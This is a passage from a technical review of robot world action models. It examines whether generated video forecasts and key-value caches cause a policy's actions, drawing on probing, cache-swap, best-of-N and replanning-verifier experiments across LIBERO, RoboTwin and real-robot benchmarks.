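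π0.5, the VLA from the patching experiments, succeeded in 65% of its trials on these tasks without any predicted video, so the tasks don't require features at future positions. The result with this video model therefore shows only that its current-frame features lack something a new action expert needs.

The policy trained with random noise reads future positions and uses the same amount of computation as iWAM when it acts, yet it failed almost completely on DROID. Extra positions and computation are therefore not enough. Generating a complete future was not enough either. When Kapoor and colleagues generated complete futures from random noise during training, the action expert fitted the demonstrations almost as badly as with a single pass, because the future has to match the actions that the expert is learning.

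On LIBERO-PRO, random noise worked as well as matched noise. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that what happens next in LIBERO's demonstrations is easy to predict, so a random future usually resembles the recorded one. In support, the mean squared pixel difference between random and recorded futures was over ten times larger on DROID than on LIBERO, though this also reflects how varied the images are. LIBERO's predictability may explain why ForeWAM, Faster-WAM and Simple-WAM can train with random noise and still do well on LIBERO-Plus.

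iWAM also worked on a real robot. It succeeded in 85% of 60 trials, compared with 80% for the policy with a generated future and 13.3% for Fast-WAM. For this test, Kapoor and colleagues used a version of iWAM that refines its actions in two steps, and its decisions took about a sixth as long as those of the policy that generates a future.

### MT-WAM's motion cache

*MT-WAM* has no future positions when the robot acts. It copies the last ten layers of the video network into a side branch that starts from features of the current frame. One stream of tokens in this branch learns to predict how far points in the image will move, using targets from a tracking program. A second stream learns to predict the DINOv2 features of future frames. The actions can read the keys and values of the motion stream, but not those of the feature stream. Since the branch depends only on the current observation,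 the system computes the motion cache once per action chunk.

The full system scored 73.7% on LIBERO-Plus. Removing the feature stream but keeping the motion stream lowered the score to 68.8%. Letting the actions read the feature stream, with the same losses and number of parameters, lowered the full system's score to 70.9%. Predicting future features therefore improved the video network during training, but letting the actions read the tokens that made the prediction did not help.

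Neither experiment removes the motion cache. Even without the feature stream, MT-WAM was about 19 points ahead of Fast-WAM, but it also had a motion loss, extra layers and a second copy of the current frame's tokens. Keeping the motion loss while blocking the actions' access to the motion tokens could isolate the cache's effect. The result might be surprising, given what happened with the feature stream.

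### ImageWAM's editing cache

*ImageWAM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces the video generator with an image-editing model. Such a model can already change a picture according to an instruction, for example by moving a cup onto a plate. ImageWAM trains it to turn the current camera image into the image 16 steps later. When the robot acts, the system runs one denoising step of this edit and stores the keys and values from every layer, but never finishes the edited image.

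The experiments mainly compare editing models. With the same training data, success on LIBERO-Plus was 71.2% with Ovis-U1, 71.8% with OmniGen2, 83.1% with a 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model and 85.2% with its 9-billion-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues describe the action expert as unchanged, but its size varied from 642 million to 1.1 billion parameters. These scores show that the choice of pretrained model matters, but not whether the unfinished edit helps, because all four policies had access to it.

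ImageWAM also has a version that reads only the features of the current image and instruction. It takes 198 milliseconds per decision instead of 263, but the paper gives no success rate for it. The closest evidence comes from Yu, Li and colleagues, whose version of the ImageWAM design had no future to read but gained about four points from learning to generate the future image. That gain measures the effect of the editing loss in training, not how much reading the edit improves the actions.

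### What probes can find

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Future for Action*, tested how much a recorded future reveals about the demonstrator's actions. They took 2,048 examples from LIBERO and trained linear probes to predict the next 32 actions from the features of V-JEPA2, a network that learned to predict missing parts of videos. They measured success by $R^2$ on held-out episodes:

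$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert^2}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded action chunk, $\hat a_i$ the probe's prediction, and $\bar a$ the average chunk. A probe that always predicts the average scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The probe scored 0.432 from the current frame alone. Adding the change in features between the current frame and one future frame raised the score to 0.538, and adding the change to a second future frame raised it to 0.584. DINOv2 and VGGT, an encoder specialised for 3D geometry, showed the same pattern with lower scores.

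These probes used recorded futures, which a robot doesn't have when it acts, and their features came from separate encoders, not a WAM's cache. The probes also averaged the features over the image, which discarded much of the information about where things are. When Gu and colleagues gave a probe all 128 image locations separately, it scored 0.591 from the current frame alone, slightly higher than the averaged features scored with two future changes. Much of the apparent gain from the future may therefore be information about the present that averaging had removed.

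Another of their tests suggests that ease of prediction is a poor reason to choose features. A linear probe on the current frame's features predicted the coming change best for VGGT, with an $R^2$ of 0.404 compared with 0.152 for V-JEPA2. Yet VGGT's features were the worst of the three for predicting actions, so a network might forecast the shape of the room very well but learn little about when to close the gripper.

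Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, probed the internal states of world action models (WAMs). Best-of-N means proposing several action chunks and executing the most promising one. At each decision, the researchers made six alternatives to the policy's chosen chunk that moved the gripper by 2 to 10 centimetres in different directions. They ran every candidate several times from the same saved simulator state to estimate its chance of success.

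They then gave each candidate to the WAM, had it imagine the result, and trained a linear probe on its final-layer states at the future positions. They measured the Spearman correlation between the probe's ranking of the candidates and the ranking by actual success, calculating it within each decision so that a probe couldn't score well just by recognising easy situations. In Cosmos Policy and Streaming-WAM, the two models they probed this way, rankings based on the imagined future were not detectably worse than those based on the real one.

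Cosmos Policy also has a value head, which is meant to evaluate the imagined future by estimating how likely the robot is to succeed. It distinguished promising situations from hopeless ones well, but it captured almost none of the differences between candidates in the same situation. The imagined future contained information about those differences, but the value head didn't use it.

Gao and colleagues then trained new readouts to determine when to depart from the policy's chunk and which alternative to use. Success rose from 76.9% to 81.6% on held-out episodes of familiar tasks, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on new tasks. The added readouts made the forecast useful. In this experiment, the model generates a future for each candidate after the candidate is fixed, so the results don't show that forecasts influence how a policy produces its actions.

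### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose a cache contains a vector $h$. A linear probe reads a forecast from it as $w\cdot h$, while the action depends on a different combination, $u\cdot h$. Now change $h$ by an amount $\delta$ for which

$$w\cdot\delta=1,\qquad u\cdot\delta=0.$$

The probe's forecast changes by 1, but the action stays the same. A change to the cache with this effect exists whenever $u$ and $w$ point in different directions. For instance, a probe might decode where a cup will be in two seconds from the cache, even though the action expert uses only the cup's current position.

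A successful probe can't distinguish this case from one in which the action follows the forecast. The action expert is a deep network, so it may also use predictive information in the cache that a linear probe fails to find.

The iWAM comparison comes closest to showing that a policy uses the activations at future positions. Both policies use the same frozen video model, and giving the action expert access to future positions turns near-total failure into near-total success. However, the two action experts were trained separately. A test within one policy would keep iWAM's trained expert and replace only the activations at future positions, as in the key-value exchanges described earlier. An even simpler test would redraw the video noise while holding the action noise fixed. If the arm then chose a different plate under the instruction "put the cup on a plate", the change must have come through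 those activations.

The next best evidence is ForeWAM's ablation, in which access to the future positions raised success from 54.8% to 76.7% when both policies were trained with the latent-action loss. This is strong evidence that the positions help, but weaker evidence that they help because they contain forecasts, since the action loss also shaped their contents.

ARPS, the policy that Gu and colleagues built after their probing tests, passes all visual information to the action expert through a small set of tokens trained to predict future V-JEPA2 features. It scored 87.3% on LIBERO-Plus, 39.2 points above Fast-WAM. The action expert must use these tokens, but they also describe the present scene, so its actions could depend on them without depending on their predictive content.

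### Prediction inside a cache-driven action

Suppose an experimenter swaps the caches of two runs, and the arm goes to the blue plate, as the new cache implies, while a generated future still shows the red one. The arm did not follow that future, but the cache may contain another forecast, so the result does not show that the robot reacts only to the present.

That forecast could be in different parts of the cache, depending on the design. In ForeWAM and iWAM, exchanging the whole cache also exchanges the future positions. In MT-WAM, it also exchanges tokens trained to predict motion. Fast-WAM's cache covers only the current frame but could still hold a forecast, because it comes from a network that learned to predict video. Without that training, success on RoboTwin fell by eight points. An experimenter should therefore exchange the current frame's keys and values separately from those of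 any future positions or motion tokens.

Exchanging positions can't separate present from future content in a cache that covers only the current frame, because the same tokens hold both. One could instead train a probe to read some future quantity from the cache, shift the cache along the probe's direction, and see whether the arm's movement changes to match. A shift of the same size in a random direction would show how much disturbing the cache changes the movement on its own.

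The time at which the gripper will close is a better quantity to test than the destination plate, because the instruction doesn't mention it. A direction that encodes "the cup will reach the blue plate" may only encode the word "blue". If shifting the cache towards an earlier closing made the gripper close early, the action would depend on the features the probe uses to decode the closing time, even though no future frame was generated. The experimenter would still need to check that the shift hadn't changed the cup's apparent distance, which could also make the gripper close early.

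## Does the generated future show what the robot will do, and why?

In familiar scenes, a generated future often predicts well what the robot will do in the next second or so. When the camera image stops matching that future, the plan may be failing. But a match doesn't show why the robot acted as it did. A generated future explains an action only if it helped cause the action, and it can predict the action perfectly without affecting it.

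### Two outputs from one cache

Suppose a policy computes its future $v$ and its action $a$ from the same conditioning cache $c$, with separate noise and no attention between them:

$$v=g(c,\epsilon_v),\qquad a=f(c,\epsilon_a).$$

Changing the instruction from the red plate to the blue plate changes both where the video shows the cup arriving and where the arm takes it. The video would therefore predict the destination in every trial, but replacing it would not change the arm's movement. Fast-WAM's mask enforces this separation between video and actions during training.

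A vaguer instruction makes a more informative test. Suppose the robot only has to put the cup on "a plate", and the policy has learned to choose the red plate 60% of the time and the blue one 40%. If the video and the action are sampled independently given the cache, they agree in $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of trials. In general, if outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, they agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. Agreement well above this level means that something besides the cache links them. The table assumes that each network has learned its task perfectly.

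| What the network does | Agreement if the instruction names a plate | Agreement if either plate will do | Effect of replacing the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes video and action separately from the cache | 100% | 52% | None |
| Computes the action from the video | 100% | 100% | The arm goes to the plate in the new video |
| Computes the video from the action | 100% | 100% | None |

Watching the robot under the vague instruction can therefore show that its actions are linked to the generated future, but not the direction of the link. Most benchmark instructions name the target, so a match between the actions and the generated future under those instructions may not show even that they are linked.

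### Comparing predicted and real frames

*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov et al., 2026) compared predictions with reality throughout whole tasks. For each chunk, its policy predicts about one second of video together with 16 actions, executes all 16, and then plans again. Unlike policies that also trained on randomised scenes, this one learned only from 50 clean demonstrations of each RoboTwin task, so the benchmark's randomised scenes were out of distribution for it.

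After each chunk, Sidorov and colleagues compared the predicted head-camera frames with the real ones. Much of a tabletop scene stays still, so even a forecast of no change can look accurate. They therefore compared the predictions with a baseline that repeats the last camera frame. In successful clean episodes, the predictions beat this baseline by a median of 9.6 decibels (dB) in PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, which means their mean squared error was about nine times smaller.

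They then grouped episodes by LPIPS, which measures how different two images look to a pretrained network. In randomised scenes, success fell from 85% with the most accurate predictions to 27% with the least accurate, a group that included a third of the episodes. In clean scenes, success stayed between 86% and 96% except in the 6% of episodes with the largest errors.

Failure could cause some of the poor predictions, because a scene may become harder to predict once the robot has dropped something. But when Sidorov and colleagues judged predictions only on the first 100 steps, randomised episodes with accurate predictions still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so late failures can't fully explain the link between accuracy and success.

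A common cause could produce the reported gap. Suppose an unfamiliar tablecloth distorts the features in the cache, so that the video predictor and the action expert both get the cup's position wrong. If the policy succeeds 85% of the time without the distortion and 27% of the time with it, the gap would appear even if no action ever depends on the generated video. Differences between tasks could also contribute, since a task that is hard to do may also be hard to predict.

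Sidorov and colleagues also reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in clean scenes and 20 in randomised scenes. In 19 of the 20 failures in clean scenes, the predicted video correctly showed what went wrong, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order or an object dropped beside its target. In randomised scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from how the policy represented the changed scene. In some of these, the video didn't match what happened, while in others it correctly showed the robot grasping a distracting object.

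The clean failures show that an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good action. They leave open whether the policy followed a video with the wrong block order or generated the video to match an order it had already chosen.

A training experiment is similarly ambiguous. Sidorov and colleagues kept two extra video-prediction tasks in a tenth of the policy's training examples. This raised success in randomised scenes by 8.0 percentage points but had no clear effect in clean ones. They argue that video training helps where bad predictions cause the failures. The extra tasks could also have improved the camera-image features that the policy uses to choose actions, as the video loss does for Fast-WAM.

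### Matching frames within a chunk

In *XGenAct*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared generated and executed frames step by step within a chunk. Their model represents actions as images in which coloured blobs mark the gripper's position and orientation in each camera view. It generates these action images alongside the ordinary video, and a decoder turns them into movements.

In one example, a simulated robot puts meat on a grill. Across a chunk of 40 steps, the generated and executed frames show the same grasp, transport and placement, with a PSNR of 21 to 24 dB. Passing real frames through the model's autoencoder and back gives about 30 dB, so compression accounts for only part of the error. Du and colleagues conclude that the robot carries out the plan as predicted. However, both of their illustrated chunks come from successful trials, so they can't show how well the predictions match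 what happens when the robot fails.

The broader test covered four new tasks with five trials each. It scored only the parts of the image where the depth had changed by more than a centimetre, so that a static background would not inflate the score. It compared each prediction with the scene that the model's own actions produced, because comparing it with a demonstration would have counted a different but successful movement as an error.

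Better actions may not require better video predictions. When Du and colleagues trained models to predict depth, surface orientation or object roles as well as ordinary video, average success on four tasks rose from 32.5% to between 52.5% and 61.25%. In a parallel set of models, adding these targets made ordinary video predictions slightly worse, with LPIPS rising from 0.39 to between 0.40 and 0.43. The two sets of models were tested on partly different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

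### When nothing moves

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, turned the match into a consistency score. If $\hat o$ is the predicted latent and $o$ the latent of the real camera image after the robot has moved, the score is

$$\exp\big(-0.1\,d(o,\hat o)\big),$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference. They measured it for Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa and LingBot-VA on RoboTwin. To remove differences in difficulty between tasks, they compared each episode only with others of the same task.

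Successful episodes tended to score higher for both models. A classifier based on the score had an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. AUC is the chance that a random success ranks above a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5. But Ruan and colleagues calculated these values only on tasks where successes had the higher average score, so a monitor that had to work on every task would probably do worse.

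The excluded tasks show that the score can be high even when the robot fails. If the robot stalls before turning on a tap, the next moment is easy to predict because nothing moves. The predicted and real scenes both become almost static, so the failed episode gets a high score. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. In both models, larger changes in the scene correlated with lower scores (−0.47 and −0.35).

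Sidorov and colleagues compared the prediction with a repeated camera frame. That comparison would expose such cases, because a static prediction is barely better than a repeated frame. A monitor could also check whether the scene is changing.

### Choosing an action by its future

Ruan and colleagues then used consistency to choose among eight candidate action chunks, each with its own predicted future. In one method, the simulator runs every candidate from the same saved state and keeps the one whose real outcome best matches its prediction. A real robot can't try every action and then go back, so they also tested a method that uses only the predictions. It averages the eight predicted futures and picks the candidate whose future is closest to the average:

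$$\bar o=\frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}\hat o^{(j)},\qquad i^{*}=\arg\min_i\, d\big(\hat o^{(i)},\bar o\big).$$

| How the system chooses | Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa | LingBot-VA on RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.6% | 90.2% |
| Highest predicted value | 67.4% | Not tested |
| Future closest to the average | 67.3% | 93.0% |
| Best match after trying every candidate | 68.0% | Not tested |

Choosing the future closest to the average produced small gains. It added about 8 successes in 1,200 trials on RoboCasa and 14 in 500 on RoboTwin, though the RoboTwin gain could still be due to chance.

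Even choosing actions by the real match added only 1.4 points on RoboCasa. The score seems to be a better indicator of whether an episode is going well than of which action would be best at a given moment. Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast in Cosmos Policy's value head.

Closeness to the average also measures only how well a future agrees with the other predictions, not whether it is correct. If five of the eight futures show the cup on the red plate and three show it on the blue one, the average lies closer to red, so the method picks a red candidate. Choosing this way helps when mistakes are rare and differ from one another. If most of the futures show the wrong plate, the method will choose a wrong future more often than a random pick would.

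Selection also gives the generated future a causal role that it may not have had inside the network. Even if the network computes each candidate movement without using the future generated for it, those futures affect what the robot does once the system uses them to choose among candidates. They can then explain why the robot executed one candidate instead of another, but not why the network proposed either.

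### A verifier that decides when to replan

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, use the predicted future to decide how long the robot should follow a chunk. They start from Motus, trained here to predict 64 actions and the matching video. While the robot moves, a small network called the verifier receives four inputs:

- the latest camera image
- the predicted video shortly before and after the present moment
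- the next planned actions
- features of the instruction and scene from the WAM.

The verifier estimates the probability $e_t$ that the next actions will still work. The robot continues if $e_t\ge 0.5$, and otherwise the WAM makes a new plan. The system stores the keys and values of everything except the latest image, so a check takes only 15 milliseconds.

The verifier learns from valid and invalid plans. The valid ones come from demonstrations and successful runs. The invalid ones come from failed runs and from demonstrations that Wang and colleagues corrupted, for instance by swapping actions, reversing the gripper command or adding noise to the later movements.

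They compared the verifier with fixed chunk lengths and with simple rules that trigger a new plan when the predicted and real images differ too much. All the policies in this table use the same trained WAM, and each setting has 5,000 trials.

| When the robot replans | Success, clean RoboTwin | Success, randomised RoboTwin | Plans per randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 actions | 84.58% | 83.76% | 4.76 |
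| After 64 actions | 87.46% | 87.40% | 1.68 |
| When latents differ | 85.76% | 85.44% | 1.77 |
| When pixels differ | 86.72% | 85.10% | 2.03 |
| When the verifier's confidence is low | 88.90% | 88.20% | 1.69 |

The verifier gained only 1.4 and 0.8 points over always executing 64 actions, and it needed about the same number of plans. So most of the time saved relative to 16-action chunks comes from the longer chunks, not the verifier.

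The verifier made more difference on a real two-armed robot. Success averaged 75.0% over six tasks with the verifier, compared with 61.7% for fixed 64-action chunks. Motus with 16-action chunks succeeded in 65.8% of trials and took about twice as long as the system with the verifier. Real movements vary more than simulated ones, so a long plan has more chances to go wrong.

Both simple mismatch rules did worse than executing 64 actions without checking. A shadow can change the image without affecting the plan, while a cup that has slipped a centimetre may make the next movement fail even though the image hardly changes. The verifier can consider the planned actions when it judges such a difference.

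The predicted video helps the verifier. On the five hardest tasks in randomised scenes, the success rate was 76.4% with the full verifier and 71.6% when the verifier lacked the video. Fixed 64-action chunks with no verifier scored 74.0%, higher than the verifier without the video.

Wang and colleagues also examined matched runs in which the verifier's output did not affect the robot's actions. The robot failed in 77.8% of the cases where the verifier would have triggered a new plan, and in 31.6% of those where it would have let the robot continue. The verifier provides a useful warning, but plans it accepts still fail fairly often.

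### What a mismatch can and cannot show

Suppose the cup slips from the gripper on the way to the red plate. The predicted video still shows it in the gripper, but the camera shows it on the table. The remaining actions will probably fail whether the network derived them from the video, the cache or both. A mismatch between the predicted video and the camera view can therefore be a sign of failure even in GigaWorld-Policy, which computes its actions without using the generated video.

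The arm may have followed the predicted path exactly and still lost the cup, so the slip doesn't show that the robot ignored its generated future. Comparing the planned movement with the arm's predicted path is a better test of whether the action agrees with that future than comparing the cup's predicted and actual final positions.

### Testing whether the future caused the action

To support a causal explanation, an experimenter has to change only the generated future, for instance by inserting a realistic video of the arm going to the other plate, as described earlier. If the arm follows the new video, the content of the future can determine where the arm goes.

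The same intervention could test whether bad predictions cause GreenWAM's failures in randomised scenes. Wherever the predicted video goes wrong, the experimenter would replace it with video of a successful movement from the same state. If many failures became successes, the bad videos were causing those failures. If success hardly changed, a perception error that affects both video and actions would be a more likely cause. RoboTwin has no built-in way to save a state, as Ruan and colleagues note, so the experimenter might have to replay each episode up to the point of replacement.

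The inserted video would be closer to what XGenAct was trained on, because in a small share of its training examples the model receives a complete video and predicts only the actions. But even if the model follows a video in this mode, it may not follow the video when it generates video and actions together.

To explain the policy's ordinary behaviour, an experimenter should swap two futures that the policy itself generated. For example, given the instruction "put the cup on a plate", the policy might generate futures showing different plates when only the video noise changes. If swapping these futures also switched the plate the arm chose, the future would be causing the choice that it predicts.
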